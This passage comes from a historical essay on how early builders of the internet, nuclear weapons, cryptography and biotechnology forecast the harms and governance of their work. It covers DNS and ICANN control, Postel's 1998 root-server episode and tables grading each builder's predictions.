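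Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency paid for a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team collected reports of flaws, found people who could fix them and told everyone else, but it could not make anyone install the fixes. It did the monitoring that Ware had proposed for his establishment, but not the enforcement. Other countries and companies set up similar teams, which formed an international association in 1990.

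Encrypting the network's traffic would not have stopped the 1988 worm. Its messages came from real computers with real accounts, so they would have been encrypted like any others. The lack of encryption that Cerf regretted therefore explains only part of what went wrong. Better passwords and software with stricter checks would have helped more, and those were the responsibility of the people who ran and programmed the computers connected to the network.

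### Platforms, privacy and national controls

The people who gave early warnings worried about others taking information from computers, and said almost nothing about who should be responsible for what users posted. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it screened messages for bad language. A rival that screened nothing had escaped liability. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Act, which removed this incentive not to screen. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and protects services that remove material in good faith.

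Section 230 does not cover federal crimes or copyright, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. A May 2025 law requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. Ware had proposed something broader in 1977, saying the government could set performance standards for network operators and hold them responsible for misuse.

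In 2001, the Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cross-border cybercrime, for signature. Its members must outlaw offences such as computer intrusion and fraud, and help one another preserve and collect electronic evidence. About 80 countries have joined. Russia never joined and promoted a wider United Nations treaty, which more than 60 countries signed in Hanoi in October 2025. Human rights groups object that the UN treaty could help governments pursue critics abroad.

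Europe also adopted the general privacy law that Ware's committee had wanted for the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation has been in force since May 2018. Much like the 1973 code, it gives people rights to see and correct their data and limits its use for new purposes. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission proposed loosening parts of the law in November 2025, mainly to reduce costs for business. About twenty American states had passed general privacy laws by the end of 2025, but Congress had not.

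The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps a version of the American protection for platforms but adds duties. The largest platforms must assess the risks they create and give researchers access to data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under the law.

Some builders expected that governments could not control what people read. John Gilmore, an early programmer at Sun Microsystems, said in 1993 that the net "interprets censorship as damage and routes around it". Packets can go round a broken switch only if there is another path. China's government controls the companies that run the country's international links, so it can filter traffic on all of them. Iran cut off nearly all foreign access during protests in January 2026. Democracies have mostly pressured platforms instead. Britain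 has required age checks for pornography since July 2025, and since December 2025 Australia has required the main social networks to keep out children under 16.

### Second thoughts

In 2002 Clark and three colleagues published *Tussle in Cyberspace*, which revised the assumptions behind the original design. The internet's early users had shared a goal, but by 2002 there were users who wanted privacy, governments that wanted to listen in, and companies that wanted to charge for things their customers would rather have free. *Tussle in Cyberspace* argued that designers could not settle such conflicts in advance and should build systems that allowed different outcomes in different places. It also argued that they should keep disputes apart, so that a fight over one function did not damage another. For example, if a company's firewall blocks every program except the web browser, other programs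 disguise their traffic as web traffic, and the company then has to inspect everything more closely.

This was a better forecast than anything in Clark's 1988 list. European and Chinese users now have very different internets on the same protocols. It was less useful as advice about institutions, because a design that lets the outcome vary tends to favour whoever has the most power locally, and the paper left the question of who should hold that power to politics.

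Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory, also changed his mind. In his March 1989 proposal, he wrote that data security was "of secondary importance at CERN", where exchanging information mattered more. By 2019 he was asking governments, companies and citizens to sign a Contract for the Web, which committed companies to respect privacy. Google and Facebook supported it, but nobody could enforce it, and the foundation that ran it closed in 2024.

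Berners-Lee's technical proposal, Solid, would let people keep their data in their own store and give each application permission to use parts of it. A person who disliked a social network could then take their photographs and contacts to another. Solid cannot stop an application from copying data it has permission to read, so users would still need a privacy law to protect them. The Flemish government in Belgium has built services on Solid, and he was still promoting it in a memoir of September 2025, but the large platforms have not adopted it. European law partly serves the same aim by requiring the biggest platforms to let users transfer their data.

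### Marks for the warners and the protocol designers

Metcalfe was right about the harm from weak passwords. Postel was right about floods of unwanted traffic and partly right about where to control them, since blocking traffic by source works only when the stated source is genuine. Licklider and Taylor were partly right about harm because they foresaw unequal access but not commercial surveillance. The table covers Baran, Ware and the designers of the internet's protocols, chiefly Cerf, Kahn and Clark.

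| Question | Baran | Ware | Protocol designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Right: he foresaw spies inside networks and the danger of linking personal records | Right: he foresaw intrusion for profit and by foreign governments, and later fraud and unsolicited messages | Partly right: they planned for failures and considered eavesdropping, but gave little weight to hostile users |
| Pace | Partly right: he said that systems would link up before safeguards were ready, but gave no date | Not addressed: he wanted rules before data banks spread, but did not say when that would be | Not addressed in their statements on security |
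| Control point | Partly right: encryption, logs and audits are now standard, but governments do not generally license system staff | Partly right: operators' duties became central, but his idea of tracking the few large computers failed once computers were cheap | Partly right: encryption did work best at the edges, but many owners neglected their machines |
| Institution | Wrong: the licensed profession he proposed never appeared | Partly right: the 1973 principles became law in Europe and for American federal agencies, but not for most American companies | Not addressed |
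| Agreement | Right: by 1968 he saw that engineers would avoid the expense of safeguards | Right: he saw that owners would pay only for protection against threats they recognised | Not addressed until 2002, when Clark and his colleagues correctly expected lasting conflict |

Secret information explains little of the difference between the people who gave warnings and the people who designed the network. Baran and Ware published their warnings, and ARPA's own researchers wrote some of the others. The designers' trust in their users looks optimistic after 1973, but their sponsor had asked for a network that would survive and connect everything, and they delivered one. Postel's case is the hardest to explain by a lack of knowledge. He described the problem of unwanted messages in 1975, but the mail standard he wrote in 1982 had no defence against them.

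## Internet names and numbers, 1983–2026: who should control them

Jon Postel, who wrote the internet's mail standard, also kept its lists of names and numbers, from his time as a graduate student in Los Angeles until he died in October 1998. For most of that time, few people outside the network cared who kept them. In his last three years, registration companies, trademark owners, international bodies and the US government fought over control of the lists, and the job began passing to a private corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN).

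### How a computer looks up a name

Computers on the internet find each other by number, but people prefer names. In the early years SRI, a research institute in California, published a single list that matched names to numbers, and every site copied it. The list became a burden to maintain as the network grew. Paul Mockapetris, a colleague of Postel's, designed a replacement in 1983, which he and Dunlap describe in *Development of the Domain Name System*. The new system divides the list among many computers in a hierarchy and lets them store and reuse recent answers.

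Suppose someone types www.example.org into a browser. The browser's computer passes the name to a resolver, a machine that an internet provider usually runs. The resolver works through the name from right to left:

1. It asks a root server where to find the servers for .org.
2. It asks a .org server where to find the servers for example.org.
3. It asks an example.org server for the number of www.example.org.
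4. It returns the number and keeps a copy of each answer for a set time.

The root is a short list showing only where each ending, such as .org, is managed. Its answers last for two days, so a busy resolver may look up thousands of .org names before it queries the root again. But if the root's editor deleted the entry for .uk, every name under .uk would stop working as the resolvers' copies expired.

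No law requires anyone to use this root. From 1996 a few firms ran alternatives with extra endings. Only a fraction of users could see these endings, according to *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. A name that most people cannot reach is of little use, and if two roots gave the same ending to different managers, the same address could lead to two different places. The root is a file that anyone can copy, unlike the physical control points that Vermeer emphasises, so its editor has power only because nearly everyone relies on the same version.

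Numbers need central coordination too, but people argue about them less because one number is generally as good as another. Postel's office gave large blocks to regional registries, which passed them on to network operators. The original system had about 4.3 billion numbers (2³²), and the last free blocks went to the registries in 2011. Organisations now sell spare numbers to one another, often for tens of dollars each.

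### Trustees and owners

Postel worked at the University of Southern California under contracts with the Pentagon's research agency. People called his office the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), but it had no legal existence of its own. NTIA wrote that the name described "a function more than an entity".

The early rules were about getting problems fixed. *Domain Requirements* (Postel and Reynolds, 1984) required every domain to have a responsible person with some technical expertise and the authority to correct misbehaving computers. *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation* (Postel, 1994), also known as RFC 1591, went further and made the manager of each top-level domain, such as .com, a trustee. The manager of a country's domain served both that country and the internet as a whole, and had to treat all applicants alike. Postel wrote that concerns about "rights" and "ownership"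 were inappropriate, and that people should think about "responsibilities" and "service" to the community.

When rivals wanted to manage the same country's domain ending, Postel generally waited for them to agree. He also avoided deciding what counted as a country by using the two-letter codes on a list that the International Organization for Standardization already kept. This rule has lasted. In February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain endings from the root. ICANN refused, saying it had to remain neutral.

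Postel tried to stay out of trademark disputes in the same way. If two parties wanted one name, the registry was only to give each the other's contact details. But while an international body maintained a list of countries, nobody maintained a worldwide list of who was entitled to which trademark. In the same memo, he called it "extremely unlikely" that anyone would create endings beyond the country codes and the seven general ones, which included .com and .org.

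### Rough consensus and running code

Engineers wrote the internet's protocols through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone could join. In 1992 David Clark summed up its method as "rough consensus and running code". Many members had just rebelled against a senior board's plan to base the next version of the internet's main protocol on a rival international standard.

Rough consensus means that a working group's chair judges, without counting votes, whether the group has dealt with the serious objections. Running code means that a proposal has to work. To advance towards a full standard, a protocol needed at least two independently written programs that could communicate using it.

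Deciding by consensus suited protocols because engineers could settle many disagreements by testing, and those who lost an argument could still build their own version. Disputes over names are harder to settle. The Acme Brick Company and the Acme Electric Corporation, two of Postel's examples, can both trade as Acme, but only one can have acme.com. No test can determine which company deserves it, and the loser has no reason to join a consensus. Names were scarce, as radio frequencies are, but engineers could easily create more by adding endings to the root.

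### The fees of 1995 and Postel's plan

Network Solutions, a company in Virginia, had been registering names under .com, .org and .net since 1993 by agreement with the National Science Foundation. It gave each name to whoever asked first. Applicants began paying $50 a year in September 1995. The National Science Foundation (1995) explained that demand had grown from 2,000 names a month in October 1994 to an expected 20,000 or more by the end of 1995, and that applicants were waiting up to five weeks.

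The National Science Foundation let Network Solutions keep 70% of the fees. By June 1996 more than 200,000 companies had registered under .com. At $50 each, they would pay $10 million a year, of which Network Solutions would keep $7 million. It had no competitor for .com names.

Postel (1996) responded with a plan for competition. *New Registries and the Delegation of International Top Level Domains* proposed up to 50 new registries, each with as many as three new endings of its own, on charters of up to five years. A registry would pay $1,000 to apply, $10,000 to start and then 1% of its income. The money would go to the Internet Society, a non-profit association, which would also take on the legal risk. IANA, the Internet Society and the Engineering Task Force would appoint a committee of seven to choose the registries. Postel compared the scheme to the licensing of radio stations.

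By now Postel understood the trademark problem well and suspected it had no solution. Owners of famous brands wanted to keep others from using their names under any ending. Owners of ordinary trademarks needed more endings, because another firm with the same name often had the .com already. Postel thought the second group was much larger and that the system should serve it. He was probably right about its size, but the famous brands had more lawyers. He also noted that American courts had already ruled for trademark owners in two cases.

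He also conceded that few companies would give up an established .com name to save money. But he argued that the number of internet users was doubling every year, so after three years the existing users would be only an eighth of the total, and new registries could compete for everyone else. Newcomers wanted .com as well, however, because it was the ending people knew. In 2025 it still accounted for about two-fifths of all registered names.

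### The Geneva agreement

The Internet Society endorsed the plan in principle, but many engineers criticised it. In August Postel reduced the maximum share of new registries in any one country from two-thirds to half, but there was still no consensus. IANA and the Internet Society then organised a committee that included two United Nations agencies, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the International Telecommunication Union.

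The committee proposed only seven new domain endings. It wanted many competing companies to sell names under all of them, rather than giving each ending to a single company. The ITU later described this idea as radical for its time. Buyers would have to accept mediation and arbitration through WIPO if a trademark owner complained. Crocker (1997) reported in *a view of Geneva meeting* that about 80 organisations signed the agreement on 1 May 1997, compared with roughly 50 that had said they would.

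But the signatures did not add the new endings to the root, which Network Solutions maintained under its federal agreement. According to NTIA, critics complained that engineers had dominated the process, that the timetable was too fast and that businesses had too little say. Some thought the plan failed to fix the lack of competition, and others thought it burdened trademark owners. The American government decided to write its own plan.

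### Eight root servers and a telephone call

Network Solutions ran the main one of the thirteen root servers, and the operators of the other twelve copied its list every day. On 28 January 1998 Postel asked some of them to copy the list from his computer in California instead. Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012) says he emailed eight operators and they complied, while Tech Monitor reported at the time that he had switched five. The two lists were identical, so the change did not affect where any name led.

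The US government published its draft plan two days later. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's internet adviser, called Postel, and on 3 February Postel told the operators to switch back because the "test" was complete.

People who knew Postel still disagree with his critics about what he was doing. Dave Crocker wrote that Postel needed to know he could route around Network Solutions if the company went rogue. Simon (2002) replied, in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, that the message of 28 January did not mention a test or a return to the old arrangement. The message called the change a "small step" towards having IANA edit and publish the root. Simon added that Magaziner had told him in a taped interview that Postel proposed the word "test" to save face. Carpenter (2025), in *Jon Postel's papers*, says that Postel was not a man to make power plays.

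Officials were not consistent either. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) quotes Becky Burr of the Commerce Department complaining that Postel had acted "without consultation with the United States government", but Magaziner said publicly that Postel had been within his rights. Whatever Postel intended, the operators did what he asked without waiting for official approval, and he gave way when the White House objected.

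### ICANN and trademark arbitration

The US government's final policy of June 1998 called for a private, non-profit corporation to coordinate names, numbers and the root. NTIA wrote that neither "national governments acting as sovereigns" nor intergovernmental organisations should take part in managing names and numbers, although governments would keep authority over their own countries' domain endings. It planned to end American oversight by 30 September 2000.

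Postel helped draft the new corporation's bylaws. The last email Carpenter saw from him was dated 28 September 1998. ICANN was incorporated in California two days later, and Postel died on 16 October, aged 55.

The government had also asked for WIPO's advice on trademarks, and in 1999 ICANN adopted arbitration rules based on it. Anyone who buys a name under .com or another general ending must agree to them in advance. To win, a trademark owner has to prove all of the following:

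- The name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark.
- The holder has no right to the name or legitimate interest in it.
- The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The panel can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award damages, and either side may still go to court. In the first case decided, a man had registered worldwrestlingfederation.com and offered to sell it to the wrestling company three days later for $1,000. A panel ordered the transfer in January 2000. WIPO alone now receives more than 6,000 cases a year.

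Arbitration works across borders because the registrar can change the record of who holds a name. It also gave the registration system a role in disputes, which Postel had tried to prevent. Critics say the panels favour trademark owners, who choose which organisation hears the case and win most cases. The win rate alone is weak evidence of bias, since many domain holders never reply to the complaint. The rules also don't help when two companies are legitimately called Acme, because the first to register the name still keeps it.

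ICANN added new domain endings much more slowly than Postel had planned. It approved its first seven in November 2000 and held its first large round in 2012, which led to more than 1,200 more. Each application in that round cost $185,000, while under Postel's plan a registry would have paid $11,000 for three endings.

### The end of American stewardship in 2016

American oversight lasted sixteen years longer than planned. The Commerce Department had to approve each change to the root. It apparently never refused one, but it could also influence ICANN in other ways. In 2005, after thousands of people wrote to complain about a proposed .xxx ending for pornography, the department asked ICANN to delay its decision. ICANN did not approve .xxx until 2011.

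In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden began to reveal the extent of American surveillance, the US Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role overseeing ICANN. Its main condition was that no government or intergovernmental body should take its place. Companies, engineers, user groups and government advisers spent two years agreeing on new powers, including a way to dismiss ICANN's board. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to block it, and the department's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. ICANN is still a Californian corporation, so it remains subject to American courts and sanctions law.

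### Proposals for control by governments

At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, China, Brazil, Iran and other countries pressed for an international body to replace American oversight. Their complaint was reasonable, because the US government had the final say over the entries for their national domain endings. Opponents feared that governments which censored the internet at home would use such a body to censor it elsewhere. The compromise left ICANN in charge and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no power to make rules. Governments also promised "enhanced cooperation" among themselves but did not define it. In 2012 Russia and several allies proposed a treaty that would have given states equal rights to manage names and numbers, but withdrew the proposal.

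Governments have had more success through ICANN's own advisory committee. The retailer Amazon applied for .amazon in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region, and ICANN did not let the application proceed until 2019.

The UN reviewed the Tunis arrangements in 2025. The *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 17 December, says that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature", meaning that companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. The resolution made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and set the next review for 2035, but it did not give any UN body power over the root.

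Governments still disagreed about their role in Internet governance, although they adopted the resolution without a vote. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), the United States objected to any standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet". India accepted the text but insisted on the "primary role of states" in global decisions. Iran complained that the resolution treated the forum as a substitute for the cooperation among governments that the Tunis summit had promised. The RCC, a Russian-based regional communications body, told its readers that the document supported a "multilateral approach", a phrase that usually means control by governments.

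### Marks for Postel

| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Partly right | By 1996 he described the trademark conflict and the registration monopoly accurately, but both had already begun, and he said little about conflict between states |
| Pace | Wrong | In 1994 he expected no new general endings, and in 1996 he expected up to 150 within the year, but ICANN approved the first seven in 2000 |
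| Control point | Right | He saw that authority depended on who edited and published the root |
| Institution | Partly right | A private non-profit body does coordinate names and numbers, but businesses, trademark owners and governments have far more say in it than his plan allowed |
| Agreement | Wrong | His 1996 timetable had a committee at work within months, but engineers, businesses and the American government did not accept the plan |

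Postel's mark for his forecast about the institution should be discounted, like the Asilomar organisers' mark, because he helped to write ICANN's bylaws. His two forecasts about new domain endings were wrong in opposite directions, so optimism alone cannot explain the errors. He knew the system very well and correctly said in 1996 that it could technically handle many more endings. The delay came from people with money or authority at stake, whom his 1994 memo had asked to think of themselves as trustees.

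## Knowledge or optimism: the two explanations tested across the cases

Jon Postel knew where control over internet names lay but misjudged how soon people would agree to add new names. Many other builders also had mixed results. A dash in the table means no mark, mostly because the forecasts concerned only secrecy and the Soviet bomb.

| Builder | Harm | Pace | Control point | Institution | Agreement |
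|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marconi, radio inventor | Partly right | Not addressed | Partly right | Wrong | Not addressed |
| Isaacs, radio manager | Partly right | Not addressed | Partly right | Right | Not addressed |
| Sarnoff, radio manager | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Szilard, physicist | – | Partly right | Partly right | – | – |
| Joliot-Curie, physicist | – | Wrong | Partly right | – | – |
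| Bush and Conant, research managers | – | Right | Right | Partly right | – |
| Franck committee, bomb scientists | Right | Right | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Bethe and Seitz, physicists | – | Partly right | Partly right | – | – |
| Groves, director of the bomb project | – | Wrong | Partly right | – | – |
| Compton and Oppenheimer in 1948, physicists | – | Wrong | Not addressed | – | – |
| Oppenheimer and the other consultants of 1946 | Right | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | Not addressed |
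| Asilomar organisers, biologists | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | Right | Not addressed |
| Diffie and Hellman, cryptographers | Right | Partly right | Right | Right | Right |
| Tuchman, head of IBM's cipher team | Partly right | Wrong | Not addressed | Wrong | Not addressed |
| Zimmermann, software engineer | Partly right | Not addressed | Right | Partly right | Not addressed |
| Micali, cryptographer | Partly right | Not addressed | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
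| Denning, computer scientist | Partly right | Partly right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| May, former Intel physicist | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Baran, network engineer | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | Right |
| Ware, computer engineer | Right | Not addressed | Partly right | Partly right | Right |
| Designers of the internet's protocols | Partly right | Not addressed | Partly right | Not addressed | Not addressed |
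| Postel, keeper of internet names | Partly right | Wrong | Right | Partly right | Wrong |

One way to compare the questions is to score each builder's answer as 1 if right, a half if partly right and 0 if wrong, then average the scores for each question.

| Question | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 7 | 9 | 0 | 72% |
| Pace | 2 | 8 | 6 | 38% |
| Control point | 6 | 13 | 1 | 63% |
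| Institution | 3 | 6 | 7 | 38% |
| Agreement | 4 | 1 | 4 | 50% |

No builder was plainly wrong about harm, but they did much worse on pace and institutions. Of the 16 builders with no dashes, seven made no forecast about whether others would accept their plans, so the average for agreement is based on only nine forecasts.

The average for institutions overstates how well the builders predicted them, because Isaacs and the Asilomar organisers helped to create the bodies they described. Of the three correct predictions, only Diffie and Hellman's came from people who had no hand in the outcome.

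### Whether knowledge helped

If inside knowledge mattered most, builders should have predicted harm, pace and the control point well, and institutions and agreement less well. The results for harm and the control point fit this explanation, but the results for pace don't.

Pace is a less technical question than it looks. Of the six wrong marks, only Joliot-Curie's came from misjudging the physics. Groves, Compton, Oppenheimer and the consultants of 1946 misjudged what Stalin would do to get a bomb. Tuchman misjudged whether anyone would pay for a key-search machine, and Postel misjudged companies and governments. It would be reasonable to reclassify pace as a political question, but a better fit obtained by doing so after seeing the marks wouldn't count as confirmation.

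Access to secrets did not help consistently either. Groves had the most access and predicted badly, while Bush and Conant had nearly as much and predicted well. Groves also consulted the industrialists who had built the American plants, and their detailed knowledge misled him. Houghton describes a DuPont official whose firm had built an ammonia plant in Moscow and who said that mechanics there had let machinery "pound itself to death". A vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant for separating uranium, including five to develop the barriers inside it. That estimate may have been sensible, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and did not need such a plant.

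Houghton calls Groves's error mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the way the Americans had. In 1948 Groves told magazine readers that the blueprints for most of the Oak Ridge works would cover about 500 acres.

Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, knew less about the bomb factories but had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945. Time reported in 1946 that he thought the Russians might have a bomb in three years, which was almost exactly right. He based his view partly on the quality of Soviet scientists and the value the country placed on science. One good guess proves little, but Langmuir had the knowledge of the Soviet Union that the prediction required.

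### Key lengths and the Soviet bomb

The dispute over the 56-bit key is a good comparison because it also depended on how soon an opponent could do something difficult and expensive. Hellman's conclusion held up, unlike Groves's, even though the cryptographers' numbers were further off as ratios. Groves's estimate of twenty years was about five times too long, while Hellman's rule about falling costs was off by a factor of nearly 40 by 1993.

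Everyone could count an encryption standard's possible keys and see that computing was getting cheaper. If Diffie and Hellman's figure of $20 million was right for 1977, the cost of a search fell tenfold about every nine years until 1993. At that rate, a 40-fold error in cost shifts the date when a search becomes affordable by about 14 years. That is a large error, but a government standard may be in use for longer. American planners predicting the Soviet bomb had neither that margin for error nor a trend to follow.

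The engineers on the official side were too hopeful about their own industry's progress and too dismissive of what an attacker could do with it. In the National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976), 20 specialists from industry, universities and government expected a memory chip to hold about a million bits by 1981, but such chips went on sale only in the mid-1980s. They also expected 250,000 logic gates on a chip by 1981, or about 2.5 million components by their own conversion. Intel's first processors with even one million transistors came out in 1989. Yet the specialists concluded that nobody could have a one-day key-search machine running before 1990, because no available chip was fast, dense, cheap and low-power all at once.

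Some critics of the standard made the opposite error. In *Foreword by Whitfield Diffie to Cracking DES* (1998), Diffie recalls that Robert Jueneman, who worked for a satellite company, predicted around 1980 that $10 million would buy a machine able to find a key in two seconds by 1995. According to Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998), the machine actually built in 1998 cost $220,000 and took an average of 4.5 days to find a key. At that price, $10 million would have bought 45 machines, which together would have taken about 2.4 hours per key, more than 4,000 times as long as Jueneman predicted. The chip company Rambus said most of the money went on design, so further copies would have been cheaper, though not thousands of times cheaper.

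### What research on experts adds

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Those who explained most things by one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty. These results fit the builders' poor record of predicting pace and institutions, although Tetlock's experts had not invented anything.

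A simple rule would also have worked for the Soviet bomb. As Gordin points out, forecasters in 1945 had only two examples: the Americans, who had succeeded in three and a half years, and the Germans, who had failed. Anyone who assumed that the Soviets would need as long as the Americans, starting from Hiroshima, would have predicted early 1949 and been more accurate than nearly everyone else. That might have been luck, since the rule relies on a single success, and Britain did not test a bomb until 1952.

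The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he describes how the people who produce technical knowledge are often less certain of it than committed users, such as managers of a missile programme. These users see the results but not the awkward judgements behind them. People who distrust the programme or favour a rival technology are also uncertain.

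In some cases, the people closest to a technology were more doubtful about it. The bomb scientists who reviewed denaturing in 1946 were more cautious about it than the report for policymakers had been. Groves, who managed the bomb project, was surer of a long monopoly than most of the physicists were. But Marconi, who defended his own tuned circuits, and Tuchman, who defended a cipher whose design he had led, were both more confident than their critics. Perhaps closeness to a technology encourages doubt mainly among people who do not also have to defend it in public.

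### Which way the errors lean

If optimism explains the mistakes, they should mostly be too hopeful. The next table sorts the "partly right" and "wrong" marks on harm, pace and agreement by whether the prediction was too hopeful. It leaves out control points and institutions, where it is often unclear which answer is the hopeful one.

| Question | Too hopeful | Too gloomy | No clear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
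| Harm | Marconi, Tuchman, Micali, protocol designers | Isaacs, Asilomar organisers, Denning | Zimmermann, Postel |
| Pace | Szilard, Joliot-Curie, Bethe and Seitz, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer, consultants of 1946, Asilomar organisers, Tuchman, May | Sarnoff, Diffie and Hellman | Denning, Baran, Postel |
| Agreement | Sarnoff, Franck committee, Micali, Denning, Postel | None | None |

By this count, 18 errors were too hopeful and five too gloomy. Five of the hopeful errors concern the first Soviet test, but without them hopeful errors still outnumber gloomy ones 13 to five. The sorting involves some judgement. For instance, predicting a long American monopoly counts as too hopeful because most of these forecasters were American or worked in the United States.

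The clearest cases of optimism are Marconi's confidence in tuning and the Franck committee's belief that only a lack of trust could prevent international control. The committee did not expect that one side might simply want the bomb. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping other countries getting the bomb. If so, agreement depended much more on a change in the two governments' interests than on trust.

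The Asilomar organisers are a serious problem for the optimism explanation, because they overestimated the harm from their own experiments. Sundaram asks whether they were trying to prevent stricter rules from outside. That could explain why scientists made a public show of caution in 1975. It is less convincing for 1971, when Berg postponed his own work and no law was expected.

Baran and Ware were pessimistic about privacy and security and were mostly right, so building a network did not in itself make people optimistic. The organisations that ignored them may have been optimistic, but it is at least as likely that they didn't want to pay.

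All five errors about whether others would agree to a plan concerned the forecaster's own plan. Sarnoff overestimated support for his broadcasting company, Denning and Micali for key escrow, the Franck committee for international control, and Postel for his new registries. When builders forecast what their opponents would do, they were often too pessimistic. Zimmermann expected an early ban on encryption, and George Davida feared compulsory review of academic papers, but neither happened.

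Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo offered an explanation for this sort of pattern in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). People who take an "inside view" treat their problem as unique and predict from their plan and the scenarios they can imagine. Taking an "outside view" means ignoring most of the details and predicting from how similar projects turned out. Kahneman's own example was a school curriculum that he and colleagues in Israel expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but which took eight years. When asked about comparable teams, one colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate.

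An outside view of governance would have lowered several builders' expectations. Where one agency could decide, Isaacs's broadcaster was created within months and the NIH guidelines came 16 months after Asilomar. Agreement among many governments or companies took much longer. Nine years passed between the Berlin protocol and American acceptance of the duty to connect, and more than twenty between the first plans for international control and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Postel allowed only months for a plan that needed the consent of engineers, trademark owners, a monopoly company and the American government.

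The inside view makes it harder to treat knowledge and optimism as competing explanations, because knowing the details can itself encourage hopeful errors. A builder who knows a plan in detail can easily picture it working, and one who knows how hard a factory was to build can easily picture a rival failing. This does not explain Asilomar, where biologists could vividly picture an accident but had little idea how often accidents happened.

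### Money and power

Commercial interest explains Marconi well, since he made bolder claims for tuning to shareholders than in a technical paper. It explains Sarnoff only partly. His faith in public goodwill suited RCA, but he greatly underestimated the number of radio buyers, and a salesman would normally overestimate it.

Interest can also produce gloom. Isaacs's warning about falling demand for sets helped his own plan.

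Marconi, Isaacs, Sarnoff, Tuchman and Micali all had a product or patent at stake in what they forecast. They made six of the hopeful errors and two of the gloomy ones. The others, who had nothing obvious to sell, made twelve hopeful errors and three gloomy ones. The lean towards hope was about as strong in both groups, so commercial interest can't be the main reason for it. This differs from Tichy's finding that business experts are the most optimistic, but a handful of builders is too few to contradict a proper survey.

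People can have an interest in a forecast without making money from it. Gordin notes that the US Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected a longer wait. Both had data to support their views. Four of the five pessimistic errors in the table also helped the forecaster's case. For example, Diffie and Hellman's alarming cost figures supported a longer key, and Denning's fear of disorder supported escrow. This suggests that many builders leaned towards whatever forecast would justify their proposals, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were exceptions. They wanted international control, which a short US monopoly would have made more urgent, but they still overestimated how long the monopoly would last.

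Political power explains the different fates of Isaacs's and Sarnoff's plans better than foresight does. The British Post Office could keep competitors off the air, and nobody in America could do that for RCA. Power does not explain why Sarnoff wrongly expected the public to welcome an RCA company.

Access to powerful people was not enough to shape policy. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied the atomic scientists' failure to influence policy and concluded that only the person who makes the decision can reliably affect it (reviewed in Langosco 2022, *Linkpost*). Szilard, for example, tried to persuade Oppenheimer that Japanese cities should not be bombed, but Oppenheimer disagreed. Szilard then drafted a petition that President Truman probably never saw. Bush was far better placed, but in September 1944 he and Conant were still arguing for releasing some information when Roosevelt and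 Churchill had already rejected openness, which Bush learned several days later (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

Langosco accepts only the weaker conclusion that influence requires a good understanding of the institutions involved. This seems to fit the evidence better. One reader replied that the Asilomar scientists were no more influential than Bohr and Szilard, and succeeded because their advice was closer to what officials already wanted.

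### Two comparative studies

Vermeer and, separately, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser have also compared builders across technologies to advise on AI policy. Aidinoff and Kaiser are more critical of builders. They write in an Issues in Science and Technology essay that scientists and engineers have "never been good at anticipating the social and political lives of their innovations". Their examples are the Cold War system of nuclear secrecy, the public argument over recombinant DNA, and the popularity of the polygraph.

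The polygraph is a useful addition because it is not one of the five technologies. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in California, used his machine to investigate a real theft in 1921. Newspapers renamed it the "lie detector", which annoyed him. Larson did not foresee the enthusiasm for the machine or its main use. Courts largely kept it out of criminal trials, but employers adopted it. By 1983, they and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring alone, although a congressional research office found little scientific evidence that the tests worked.

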